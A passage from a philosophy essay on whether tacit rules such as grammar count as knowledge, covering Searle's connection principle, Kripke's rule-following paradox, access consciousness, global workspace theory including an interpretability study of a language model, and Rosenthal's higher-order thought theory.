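3. Facts about behaviour and neurons can't by themselves amount to an aspect. A complete record of the man's movements and nerve signals would not make it the case that he wants the stuff as water.
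4. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing is there except neurons and what they are doing.
5. But unconscious mental states do have an aspect. A woman who is fast asleep still believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and she may have no belief about the tallest structure of 1900, which is the same tower.
6. The neurons must therefore owe this aspect to something else, and the only candidate is their ability to produce a conscious thought that has it.

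Searle argues that an unconscious mental state has to be one that could become conscious. A sleeping woman's belief about a tower qualifies because she can think of the tower when she wakes, but the rules of grammar, as Chomsky describes them, cannot become conscious. Searle explains the pattern in speech by a neural mechanism that produces it and a function that it serves, rather than by a represented rule that causes speech to fit it. For example, when a person's head turns, the eyes turn the other way and the scene stays steady. A circuit that connects the two movements and the usefulness of a steady image are enough to explain this, without supposing that the brain follows a rule about matching them.

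The weakest part of the argument is the move from the third step to the last. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, asks in what sense the neurons are not enough. If Searle means that facts about neurons don't logically entail an aspect, neurons might still cause one, as he thinks they do when a person is conscious, and no connection to consciousness would be needed. If he means that neurons can't cause an aspect, the claim might apply to all neurons, but then there could be no conscious thoughts either, which Searle would reject. If it applies only to neurons whose activity is unconscious, he has assumed what he set out to prove. Ludwig still accepts the connection principle, but he thinks a better argument for it would start from the question of what makes an unconscious state one person's rather than another's.

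Jürgen Schröder objects to the last step in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, a commentary on Searle's article. He argues that being able to become conscious does not preserve an aspect the way being conscious does. If the sleeping woman has only neurons that could cause a thought about the Eiffel Tower, it is unclear why we should say that she has a belief now rather than that she will have one when she wakes. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, points out that a seed can cause a tree, but nobody calls the seed an unconscious tree.

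### What could become conscious

The principle also depends on what "could" means. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, imagine that a drug company invents a "consciousness pill", which lets people observe the workings of their own language system. Anyone could then settle a question about English grammar by asking a speaker who had taken one. Chomsky's followers could accept that such a pill is possible, because they claim that the rules are unconscious, not that nothing could ever make them conscious. If the possibility of such a pill is enough to make the rules "accessible in principle", the principle doesn't count against them.

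Searle might instead require that the very same state could have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore doubt that all unconscious mental states meet this condition, and mention the experience of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in this position often guess the first letter and the number of syllables correctly. When the word comes, they can do much more with it, and a state with such different effects may not be the same state. Stich's account of the pupils is similar, since he thinks the question produces a new belief rather than exposing an old state.

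Ned Block raised a related objection. Searle allows that someone could want water even if a blockage, such as brain damage, kept the desire from ever becoming conscious. Block imagines people with such a blockage and calls them the Less Conscious People. They seem to count as wanting water because they are in the brain state we are in when we want water, and in us that state can become conscious.

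Block then describes the More Conscious People. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". Roughly, they leave out the hard "g" in words formed from a verb, as "singer" is from "sing". If someone tells them that to "bling" is to look under tables, they will call a person who does it a "blinger", without the hard "g", so they haven't just memorised a list. Ordinary speakers are not conscious of using this rule, but the More Conscious People are, and Block supposes that both groups use it by means of the same brain state. The More Conscious People are to us as we are to the Less Conscious People. If our desire for water makes the Less Conscious People's state accessible in principle, then the More Conscious People's awareness makes our rule accessible in principle too. The same story would work for any rule a linguist proposed, so the connection principle would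 exclude none of them.

Searle's best reply is probably to borrow Stich's idea of a blocked belief. In the Less Conscious People, something prevents a desire from becoming conscious as it normally would. Our rules of pronunciation, so far as anyone knows, have no way of becoming conscious that could be blocked. This reply would preserve the distinction but weaken the principle, which was supposed to follow from what intentionality is. Whether a brain state is mental would then depend on what normally happens in creatures of that kind, and two creatures in the same brain state could differ in whether they have a mental state at all.

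Block also asks which kind of consciousness Searle means. If he means availability for reasoning and report, a state can become conscious without changing in itself, and it is hard to see how becoming available could give it an aspect. If he means experience, as he later insisted, he has to show that there is nothing it is like to have the rules. A speaker's failure to report such an experience shows only that none is available to the parts of her that do the reporting.

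None of these objections applies to Stich, who never claims that a hidden rule couldn't be mental. The pill would remove his reason for denying that speakers believe their rules, so long as it let them reason with the rules as well as observe them. It would not have to make them think about themselves. Nor would thinking about herself be enough for a speaker. If a linguist assures her that she has the rule for "seem" and teaches it to her, she can correctly attribute it to herself, but so far she has only a new belief alongside the old state, like Stich's linguist. Self-awareness can answer the complaint about consciousness only if it makes the rule itself accessible to her.

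### Following a rule and acting in accord with it

The pill would not help with the complaint about standards. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 when told to "add 2". He continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he answers that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4".

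Acting in accord with a rule is just conforming to it. Following a rule involves more, because a follower can make a mistake by the standard of the rule he is following. An inner cause doesn't supply that standard. Whatever made the pupil write 1004 explains that number just as well as it explains the earlier ones, and does not make it a mistake. It also isn't enough that he thinks he is following the rule. If it were, whatever seemed right to him would be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that in that case we could not speak of "right" here.

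Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57, which is harmless, since there must be some numbers larger than any she has added. Now she works out 57 + 68 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which works like this:

- if x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y;
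- otherwise, x quus y = 5.

Since 68 is not less than 57, 57 quus 68 is 5. If she meant quus all along, she should now answer 5, not 125. Every sum she has done fits both plus and quus. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

She might say that she learned a general method. To find x plus y, one counts out x marbles, counts out y more, and counts the whole heap. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so that it means ordinary counting for small heaps but always gives 5 for a heap made by joining a heap of 57 or more marbles to another. If she explains "count" by another rule, he will reinterpret that rule too.

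Nothing she could find by looking inward would make 125 the right answer, even though Kripke lets her know everything about her own past behaviour and experience. She may remember saying "I mean addition" to herself, but the sceptic has already asked what she meant by such words. She may have pictured two heaps being pushed together, but the picture doesn't show what to do with heaps larger than any she has dealt with. There might even be a special feeling that goes with adding, as unmistakable as a headache, but it wouldn't show her that the answer is 125.

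Her brain and her habits seem more promising, since they dispose her to answer 125 and not 5, but they may also dispose her to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry and answering 115 when she is tired. If she means whatever she is disposed to say, then 115 is correct when she is tired. She also has no disposition to give the sum of numbers so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Balcarras's bent grammar relies on the same gap in dispositions. Kripke adds that even a complete set of dispositions would settle only what she *will* say, and she wants to know what she *should* say.

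Kripke's answer, which he finds in Wittgenstein, is to consider how other people treat her instead of looking for a fact about her alone. They count her as meaning plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when she goes wrong. Some philosophers reply that meaning plus is a basic kind of fact, and that the sceptic has no right to demand an explanation of it in other terms. Kripke thought this reply desperate, though he didn't claim to have refuted it.

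Whoever is right, the sceptic's argument gives no special reason to doubt rules beyond awareness. People are as conscious of the rule for addition as of any rule they have, and the sceptic's doubts apply to it in full. If something makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57, the same sort of thing may make "seems sleeping" incorrect for a speaker who can't say why.

Ruth Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) proposes that evolutionary history can provide a standard of correctness. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning onto a course that depends on how her image moves across his eye. Males whose turns fitted a certain rule caught females and left descendants, so the mechanism that controls the turns has the function of fitting that rule. A fly that turns the wrong way has failed by this standard, although he is aware of no rule. On this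 account, the loose wire in Syst could cause a real malfunction if Syst had the right sort of history. But neither the fly nor Syst treats what it did as a mistake.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian thinks reasoning requires more than a cause or a function. In *What Is Inference?* (2014), he describes someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concludes that they are. He contrasts this person with a habitually gloomy man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the man doesn't infer the second from the first. According to Boghossian's *taking condition*, a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

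Boghossian is writing about reasoning that people do themselves, not processes in the visual system, so he can accept that perception involves inference in Harman's looser sense. But if his condition is right, Syst's rule for "b" leads to a pronunciation without Syst reasoning from one to the other.

The condition may require too much. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means having a further belief that they do. The woman who remembers the rain now has three beliefs and still has to get from them to the conclusion that the streets are wet. If she does so by inference, she must take all three to support the conclusion, which adds a fourth belief and starts the same regress as in Carroll's story of the Tortoise. If the third belief just causes her to reach the conclusion, she seems no better than the gloomy man.

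In *Blind Rule-Following* (2012), Boghossian raises the same problem for following rules in general. Suppose a man's rule is to answer any email that needs a reply as soon as it arrives. The natural view is that he follows the rule because he intends to conform to it. When an email arrives, he has to infer that he should answer it now because it needs a reply. If making an inference itself requires following a rule, then on the natural view he first needs another intention and another inference, and so on without end, so he will never answer the email. People must therefore follow some rules *blindly*, without being guided by any intention or belief. Wittgenstein had also written that when he obeys a rule, he does not choose but obeys it blindly.

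Blind rule-following is much harder to define. Without an intention, only the person's dispositions seem to be left, and Kripke argued that dispositions can't determine which answers are right. Boghossian suggests that we may have to accept rule-following as basic, meaning that we can't explain it in other terms. That would give the taking condition a basis, but we would still have no test for whether a speaker, a hoverfly or a program meets it.

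Self-awareness would not supply what is missing. The woman takes the rain to support the conclusion that the streets are wet, and she need not think about herself to do so. If she adds the thought "I am following a rule of logic", she has one more belief to apply, and the sceptic can ask which rule she means. An engineer could likewise let Syst monitor itself by adding a second copy of its fifteen rules and an alarm that sounds whenever its pronunciation departs from that copy. The alarm would catch the loose wire in the first copy. But if the wire for "b" came loose in both copies, Syst would pronounce "bad" as "pad" and no alarm would sound. If it came loose only in the second, the alarm would sound every time Syst said "bad" correctly.

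## The case that availability matters and self-awareness does not

Syst pronounces its strings the same way whether its rule for an initial "b" is a line of text or a wire. Suppose an engineer connects Syst to a second program, which chooses practice words for a child who can't yet make the "b" sound. If the rule is a line of text, the second program can read it and leave out every string that starts with "b". If the rule is a wire, the second program has to have Syst pronounce each string, then drop those that start with the sound.

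Arguably, the combined system knows the rule if it is text and merely has it if it is a wire. On this view, a rule becomes a system's own knowledge once the system's other processes can use it. This is a stricter requirement than Evans and Davies set, since a wire can pass their tests. But it doesn't require self-attribution, because the second program can use the rule without representing it as Syst's, or representing Syst at all. Stich's inferential integration is similar, though he also counted conscious access as a mark of belief.

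### Access without experience

Ned Block's notion of access consciousness gives the view a more exact form. In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995), he says that a content is access-conscious only if it is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He didn't think control of speech was strictly necessary, because he wanted chimpanzees to be able to qualify. By "rational" he meant to exclude information that only steers behaviour automatically, as it seems to in patients with blindsight. These patients can often guess correctly what is in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing.

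Taken strictly, the definition covers only contents that are ready for use now. But Ruth knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois even when she is asleep, so an account of knowledge based on access should require only that a content can become ready for use when needed.

Block distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness and from two forms of self-awareness, which he calls *monitoring* consciousness (having some inner representation of one's own states) and *self-consciousness* (being able to think about oneself as oneself). Access requires neither form of self-awareness. A woman who reads that a bridge is closed and tells a friend to take another road has used what she read in reasoning and in speech, but she was thinking about the bridge, not about herself or her own states.

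To separate access from experience, Block imagines a patient with "superblindsight". Experimenters have to prompt real blindsight patients to guess, usually between options such as X and O. Block's patient learns to prompt himself. Eventually the thought that there is an X to his left just comes to him, as the solution to a puzzle sometimes does. He can report the X, reason about it and reach for it, but he has no visual experience of it.

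If Block's patient has reliable thoughts about the X, it seems natural to say that he knows it is there. He may have had to think about himself while learning to make himself guess, but he no longer does. The patient is imaginary, so the case can't establish that a brain could work this way, but it does make it hard to maintain that "access" and "experience" mean the same thing.

### How a content becomes available

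*Global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, offers a mechanism for access. As the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work quickly, in parallel and largely on their own. On this account, becoming conscious of a piece of information means that the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all the processors, so that any of them can use it. Some of them produce speech, which is why people can usually report what they are conscious of.

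In Dehaene and Naccache's version, neurons with long fibres do the broadcasting. When a stimulus is strong enough to notice, activity suddenly grows and spreads across the brain after about a quarter of a second, which they call *ignition*. A weaker stimulus produces a small wave of activity that dies away. A stimulus at the threshold sometimes causes ignition and sometimes only the small wave, with little in between. The workspace also holds very little at once, so people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

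Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What Is Consciousness, and Could Machines Have It?*, distinguished this *global availability* from *self-monitoring*, a system's ability to obtain information about itself, such as how likely it is to be right. They illustrated the lack of global availability with a car's low-fuel light. The light comes on, but nothing else in the car changes, and the car drives past petrol stations on its navigation map. With global availability, the car's parts could share the information and deal with the problem together.

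They also argued that self-monitoring and global availability can each occur without the other. Typists slow down after a mistake even when they don't notice it, so some self-monitoring happens without global availability. And a person can recall a memory, and have it available for any use, without an accurate sense of how far to trust it.

But Dehaene and Naccache think that a conscious machine would need both properties, and that a system must model its own capacities to route information well. The car could use its information more sensibly if it had an estimate of its fuel gauge's accuracy. Such an estimate is self-awareness only in the weak sense in which a phone that displays its battery level is self-aware, and it isn't what makes the fuel level available to the navigation system.

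### Knowledge in a system and knowledge to it

The philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith applied a similar distinction to skills in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). They considered trained networks, which mix together everything they have learned about a subject, so that nothing can use one part without the rest. They called this knowledge *in* the system that is not yet knowledge *to* the system. In *Learning and Labeling*, a commentary on their article, Dennett (1993) compared it with the behaviour of a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest without understanding the obvious benefit of doing so.

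Children, unlike cuckoos, seem able to get at what their skills contain. Karmiloff-Smith (1994), in *Précis of Beyond modularity*, calls the process *representational redescription*. She proposes that children don't stop once they can do something well, but go on to represent the same information again in more usable forms. Her theory has these levels:

- **Implicit (I).** The information is part of a procedure, which the child can only run as a whole.
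- **Explicit 1 (E1).** The child has a simpler representation whose parts other processes can use, but she is not conscious of it.
- **Explicit 2 (E2).** She is conscious of it but can't yet put it into words.
- **Explicit 3 (E3).** She can state it.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith combine the last two levels as E+. The older representations remain, so a child who can explain a skill can still use it without thinking. The psychologist Abrahamsen (1993) writes in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* that Karmiloff-Smith's data for several subjects place level I at three or four years, E1 at five, and E+ at about six or seven.

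The best-known evidence comes from drawings. In *Constraints on Representational Change* (1990), Karmiloff-Smith asked children between about four and eleven to draw a man and then "a man that doesn't exist", and did the same with houses and animals. Nearly all could easily draw an ordinary man. For the man that doesn't exist, the younger children, of about four to six, mostly changed the size or shape of something or left a part out. Those of about eight to ten also moved parts around, added extra ones, or borrowed them from other things, such as wings for a house. When she asked some five-year-olds to draw a man with two heads, most gave the second head its own body and limbs. They seemed unable to interrupt the procedure once they had started it.

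Young children may be less rigid than this suggests. Zhi, Thomas and Robinson (1997) found that many could draw a two-headed man after seeing a picture of one, so some of Karmiloff-Smith's five-year-olds may just not have understood what she wanted.

An earlier experiment shows that available information can also be wrong. In *If You Want to Get Ahead, Get a Theory*, Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder had children balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some of the blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Children of four or five balanced them by feel. Those of six or seven put every block on the bar at its midpoint and said the weighted ones couldn't balance. Children couldn't balance both kinds again until they were eight or nine. The six- and seven-year-olds had a rule they could apply to any block and even give as a reason, but the rule was false, so it wasn't knowledge. Availability is therefore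 at most one requirement for knowledge.

Abrahamsen thinks the drawings can be explained without any redescription. She imagines a girl, Paloma, who has concepts of a head, arms and legs, and uses them to build a procedure for drawing a person. With practice, the steps become linked to each other and lose their links to the concepts. Later, Paloma acquires a general ability to use a concept to find the matching part of a procedure, so she can find the legs and leave one out. Later still, she learns to rearrange the concepts themselves, and draws a person with an arm and a leg swapped. She never forms a new representation of how to draw, but becomes better at using the ones she has.

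The difference matters because it determines whether an older child resembles Stich's linguist, who ends up with a new belief about a rule alongside the old state that helps her understand sentences. If Karmiloff-Smith is right, the child is in a similar position, except that her new representation comes from the old one rather than from research. If Abrahamsen is right, the old procedure itself has become available. Abrahamsen admits that her account faces a difficulty, because a general ability should improve everything a child does at about the same time, whereas Karmiloff-Smith holds that each subject develops separately. But the ages in Karmiloff-Smith's data are close enough together that Abrahamsen doubts the subjects are wholly independent.

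Neither account had a working mechanism. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested that a system might copy a trained network and remove the least useful units from the copy. The copy would be simpler and easier to use elsewhere, while the original kept doing its old job. Abrahamsen replied that a simple network blends the steps of a procedure together, and that it isn't obvious how removing units would separate them. She called theorists such as Karmiloff-Smith "priests" and the people who build models "engineers", and ended by asking for someone to try redescription in a real network.

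Dennett also says that nobody knows how redescription begins, but he suspects that it depends on language. A small child hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and repeats it, both near the stove and at other times. The words become familiar before she understands them, so she can recall them and compare them with other things. Dennett likens such labels to check marks on boxes already searched, which replace a hard question (have I looked in here?) with an easy one (is it marked?). Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought the order was the reverse, and that people can use language because they can already redescribe what they know, an ability that some other mammals may share.

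Dennett says that a polar bear deals expertly with snow but can't consider snow in general. He also says that a dog can't wonder whether cats are animals or ask itself whether it knows what cats are. Only that last question would require the dog to think about itself. So even if availability depends on language, it needn't depend on self-awareness.

### A workspace in a language model

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which changes the activations from the previous layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked in the middle layers for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point, even if not immediately. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

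Let h(ℓ, t) be the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t in a text. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in it would affect the activations in the final layer, at that position and every later one:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The researchers averaged over a thousand texts because some activations might lead to "spider" in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Multiplying any activations at layer ℓ by J(ℓ), and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words, gives a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. They call this the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a table of rates of change like J(ℓ). Each word has its own direction among the activations, and the *J-space* consists of whatever one can build from a small number of these directions, usually 25 or fewer.

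The J-space affects what the model reports, as expected given that the method looks for words the model is disposed to say. It also affects reasoning that the model never puts into words. When the researchers gave the model the phrase "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the phrase nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements gave the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5.

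The same content can also serve several purposes. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent instead. Across similar questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the original word had been only weakly present.

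The model didn't need the J-space for other tasks. Given a passage in Spanish, it named the language and a famous author who wrote in it, Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it named French and Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The J-space also resembles a global workspace in its structure. It plays this role only in the middle layers, where it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. Later parts of the network respond to it unusually strongly. When the researchers blended two countries into one ambiguous word, the early layers represented the mixture, but from the start of the middle layers the activations mostly settled on one country or the other.

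Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. They don't claim to have found everything the theory attributes to the brain, since the model has no clearly separate processors and no loops that send information back to earlier layers within a single pass. Their lens can identify only concepts that have a single word or word fragment, and they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

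Their most direct evidence about self-awareness comes from a model that had only learned to predict text and had not yet been trained as an assistant. It already had a J-space, but the J-space didn't seem to favour any point of view. The researchers gave both versions a message from someone who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and no longer felt any pain. While reading it, the finished assistant had words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" in its J-space, but the earlier model had only words such as "pain" and "now". Dehaene and colleagues conclude that the earlier model had global availability but apparently not self-monitoring. It might have monitored itself in a way the lens can't detect, but if they are right, information can be widely available in a system that has nothing like a self.

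### Having the verdict and having the rule

A speaker can use her judgment about "the child seems sleeping" for many purposes, but not the rule behind it. Similarly, Block's superblindsight patient can freely use the fact that there is an X to his left, but he has no access to how his visual system tells an X from an O. On global workspace theory this should be common, because a processor can broadcast its result without broadcasting the steps that produced it.

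Something similar seems to happen in the language model. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest contents of the J-space, apart from words that the model was already likely to say next. The model then got almost all questions that took two steps of reasoning wrong, but it judged whether sentences were acceptable about as well as before. Anthropic, which makes the model, also lists using correct grammar among the things that don't involve the J-space.

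A question can bring some of the missing information into the J-space. When the model had to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it produced "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear in its J-space. When the researchers instead asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared there as the model read the same passage. Classifying a word as an adjective, however, does not amount to having the rule for "seem".

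Even when the right information appears in the J-space, it may not be what guides the behaviour. The model could continue a passage and break the lines at about the right width with no numbers in its J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. They then replaced every count in the forties with its counterpart in the sixties, and the answer changed to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke lines when it was only continuing the passage. The researchers haven't worked out how contents enter the J-space, so the count the model reports might come from the one that controls its line breaks, or the model might work it out separately.

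The Syst example suggests a way to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose the engineer changes the line of text so that an initial "b" now produces the sound of "p". If the second program reads that line, it will stop leaving out strings that begin with "b". If it uses a list it made earlier by having Syst pronounce everything, its choices will stay the same, even if the list was accurate then. The corresponding test for a language model would be to change whatever makes it use "seem" correctly and see whether its explanation of the rule changes too. Gurnee and colleagues mostly worked in the other direction, changing the J-space and observing what the model did.

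A follower of Chomsky might answer that the speaker's rule for "seem" is already available, because she uses it to talk, listen, read and write. Anyone who holds that availability matters must say how widely available a rule has to be. If it only has to serve a second process, nearly every tacit rule is known, but if it has to be ready for use in reasoning, as Block's definition requires, the rule for "seem" is not. The stricter requirement seems better, because it explains how the speaker's grammar differs from Ruth's knowledge of Chicago, which Ruth can use for purposes she hadn't thought of when she learned it. A speaker who could use her rule to write exercises for foreign students would meet this requirement, even if she never realized that she followed the rule herself.

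## The case that conscious knowledge needs a thought about one's own state

A speaker who writes exercises on "seem" is normally aware of thinking about the rule as she writes, even if she has never realised that she follows it herself. The rule's availability doesn't seem to explain this awareness, since a program could use a line of text about the letter "b" without registering that it was doing so. The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that this kind of awareness makes a mental state conscious. On his *higher-order thought theory*, a state is conscious only if its owner has a further thought that she is in it.

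### Rosenthal's argument

Rosenthal (1986), in *Two Concepts of Consciousness*, starts from the fact that people can think or feel something without being aware of it. For example, a man's wife may notice that he is angry before he does, and we would then say that his anger was not yet conscious.

1. A conscious state is a mental state that one is conscious of being in.
2. Being conscious of something generally means having some sort of thought about it.
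3. So a state is conscious if one has, at about the same time, a thought that one is in it.
4. People's awareness of their conscious states seems immediate, so this thought must not rest on inference or on observing oneself.

The first step is called the *transitivity principle*. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, treats it as common sense that tells us what a theory of consciousness has to explain. The second step is easier to doubt, because we are also conscious of things by perceiving them, and David Armstrong held that we perceive our own mental states too. Rosenthal answers that we have no sense for perceiving mental states, so inner perception may be little more than a metaphor.

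The psychologists Dienes and Perner, in *When knowledge is unconscious because of conscious knowledge and vice versa*, give an example that shows why the last step is needed. A driver swerves, wonders why, and concludes that he must have seen the truck. His thought is true, but inferring it doesn't make the seeing conscious. A passenger could have reached the same conclusion from the way the car moved. Similarly, a patient with blindsight may infer that he must be seeing something when the experimenter tells him that his guesses keep turning out right, but his seeing is still unconscious.

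Only inferences that the person is conscious of making matter here. If an unconscious process in the driver had used the same evidence, and the thought that he was seeing a truck had come to him without any inference he noticed, the theory would count his seeing as conscious. Rosenthal thinks consciousness is a matter of how a person's mental life appears to that person, and an unnoticed inference is no part of that appearance. If Rosenthal is right, it is less odd that whether the driver's seeing is conscious can depend on whether he notices himself inferring.

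Rosenthal holds that people have thoughts about their own mental states all the time, but that these thoughts are usually unconscious, which would explain why most people would say they rarely have them. The thought that one sees a truck would be conscious only if one also had a third-order thought about it, which happens mainly in introspection, when one deliberately attends to one's own mind. Allowing these thoughts to be unconscious also prevents a regress. If they had to be conscious, the thought that made the seeing conscious would need another thought to make it conscious, and so on for ever.

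A drawback of this reply is that nobody can check the theory by looking inward for the thoughts. Rosenthal posits them because of what they explain. For example, people who learn the vocabulary of wine tasting come to notice differences they used to miss. If they are aware of their sensations by having thoughts about them, finer concepts should make them aware of finer differences. This gives the theory some support, though training might also change the sensations themselves.

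Peter Carruthers proposed the weaker requirement that one be *disposed* to think that one is in the state. This would bring the theory closer to Block's access consciousness, which also concerns what a person is ready to do. Rosenthal doubts that a mere disposition to have a thought could make anyone aware of anything.

### How thin the "I" may be

Rosenthal argues that a higher-order thought has to be about oneself, because a thought can pick out a particular mental state only if it is a thought that someone is in that state. A thought about toothache in general would not make anyone's toothache conscious.

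However, the thinker doesn't need much of an idea of who she is. According to Rosenthal, we can take the thought to be that whoever has this very thought is also in the state in question. It need not include her name, past or appearance. He suggests that a fuller sense of oneself could develop out of many such thoughts, once enough of them are conscious.

Even this thin "I" excludes some thoughts. The speaker who fails to recognise her own voice on an old recording has a thought about her own habit, but she doesn't think of the habit as belonging to whoever is having the thought.

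Someone might object that thinking of "whatever individual has this very thought" requires a concept of a thought, which could be harder to acquire than a concept of oneself. Rosenthal is describing the content from outside, so the thinker may not need to be able to describe it that way herself. But then something else about her has to give her thought this content, and it isn't obvious what.

### From "butter" to "I see that this word means butter"

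Dienes and Perner reach a similar view by asking how much of what a person knows she actually represents. In *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, they say that a representation makes a distinction explicit only if something in the representation varies with that distinction. A honeybee's dance represents the direction of nectar explicitly, because the angle of the dance varies with the direction. The dance is also about nectar, since its function is to guide other bees to nectar, but it represents this only implicitly, because nothing in the dance varies with whether it is about nectar or something else.

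Suppose a psychologist flashes the word "butter" at a woman so briefly that she can't say what it was. If he then asks her to name a dairy product, she is more likely to say "butter" than if he had not shown her the word. Dienes and Perner distinguish several things she might represent explicitly, each adding to the one before.

1. A property. She has only something like "butter", and nothing in her ties it to a particular word.
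2. The attribution of the property to a thing: the word in front of her has the meaning "butter".
3. That this is a fact. Representing something as a fact lets her distinguish it from what might be so or used to be so. Dienes and Perner say that children become able to do this at about 18 months.
4. Her own attitude: she *sees* that the word in front of her has the meaning "butter".

They think the flash takes her only to the first level. That is enough for her to answer the question about dairy products, because "butter" only has to come to mind. It isn't enough if the psychologist asks which word he flashed, because she has no representation of a word having been there. She does better if he invites her to guess, since she can then say whatever comes to mind first.

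Perner and Dienes (1999), in *Deconstructing RTK*, add that the levels don't depend on language. An animal that can attach a property to one object and not another has reached the second level, even if it has no words. They also discuss a counterexample to the order of the levels. In each turn of a game, one of several individuals is highlighted, and the player names that individual without representing that it is highlighted, so the individual is explicit and the property is implicit. Perner and Dienes accept the example but reply that being highlighted has more to do with how the individual affects the player than with the individual itself. They also point out that the player must represent some other property of the individuals to tell them apart.

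The fourth level is what Rosenthal requires, since "I see that the word in front of me means 'butter'" is a thought about one's own seeing. A woman who had reached only the third level would represent a fact about the word, but she would be in the same state whether she saw it, guessed it or imagined it. Dienes and Perner conclude that knowledge is conscious only if, roughly, one knows that one has it, so responding correctly to something isn't enough.

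As evidence, they point out that people who are conscious of a word can normally say whether they are seeing or hearing it. We would expect this if a representation of one's own attitude is what makes knowledge conscious. But it would also be true if knowledge became conscious in some other way and then made such questions easy to answer.

Rosenthal's argument also does not support the stronger claim that conscious knowledge requires knowing that one knows. He requires only a thought, which can be mistaken or true only by luck. Unlike the KK principle, which applies to all knowledge, this requirement applies only to conscious knowledge, because Dienes and Perner allow that a person can know something unconsciously.

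The ban on conscious inference raises a difficulty about ordinary knowledge. If someone asks Ruth how she knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois, she may recall a geography lesson and conclude that she knows it because her teacher said so. It would be absurd if this made her knowledge unconscious. Dienes and Perner reply that knowing is a lasting condition, which Ruth is in even when she isn't thinking about Chicago. Her conscious state is thinking with conviction that Chicago is the largest city, and she doesn't have to infer that she is in that state. By contrast, a man who picks the right capital in a quiz may notice how quickly he answered and conclude that he must have known. His conviction was unconscious because he learned of it by conscious inference.

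### One network that judges another

Rosenthal doesn't explain how a brain could come to represent its own states. In *The Radical Plasticity Thesis*, the psychologist Cleeremans (2011) proposes that it learns to. He starts with a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature. He argues that it isn't aware of temperature, because it doesn't know that it has this sensitivity and doesn't care whether the room is hot or cold.

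Learning alone does not remove the first of these defects. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given "Maria" and "wife", it had to produce "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the inputs marked Maria as Italian. After training, some units inside the network nevertheless distinguished the Italians from the English. The network used this distinction to find the right relative but could not use it for anything else. Cleeremans describes this, in Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, as knowledge in the network but not for the network.

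He suggests that the brain also continuously and unconsciously redescribes its own activity to itself. These descriptions have to be outside the causal chain from input to response. It is not enough for one representation to depend on another, because each layer of an ordinary network already redescribes the layer before it.

*Higher order thoughts in action* (Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest description of a model with this design. A first network learns a simple task, such as telling one kind of stimulus from another. All of its units, from input to output, feed into a second network, which learns to judge whether the first has responded correctly, in effect betting on each answer. Cleeremans used pairs of networks to simulate how performance and awareness are related in different tasks.

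A network can succeed at this kind of judgment without representing the rule behind the answers it judges. Suppose the first network pronounces 100 of Syst's 125 strings correctly. A second network that always answered "right" would be correct 80 per cent of the time without having learned anything about individual answers. To do better, it would have to find something in the first network's activity that tends to go with mistakes. Even then, it might have second-order information only about answers, such as that the answer to "bad" is reliable, and not represent the rule for "b".

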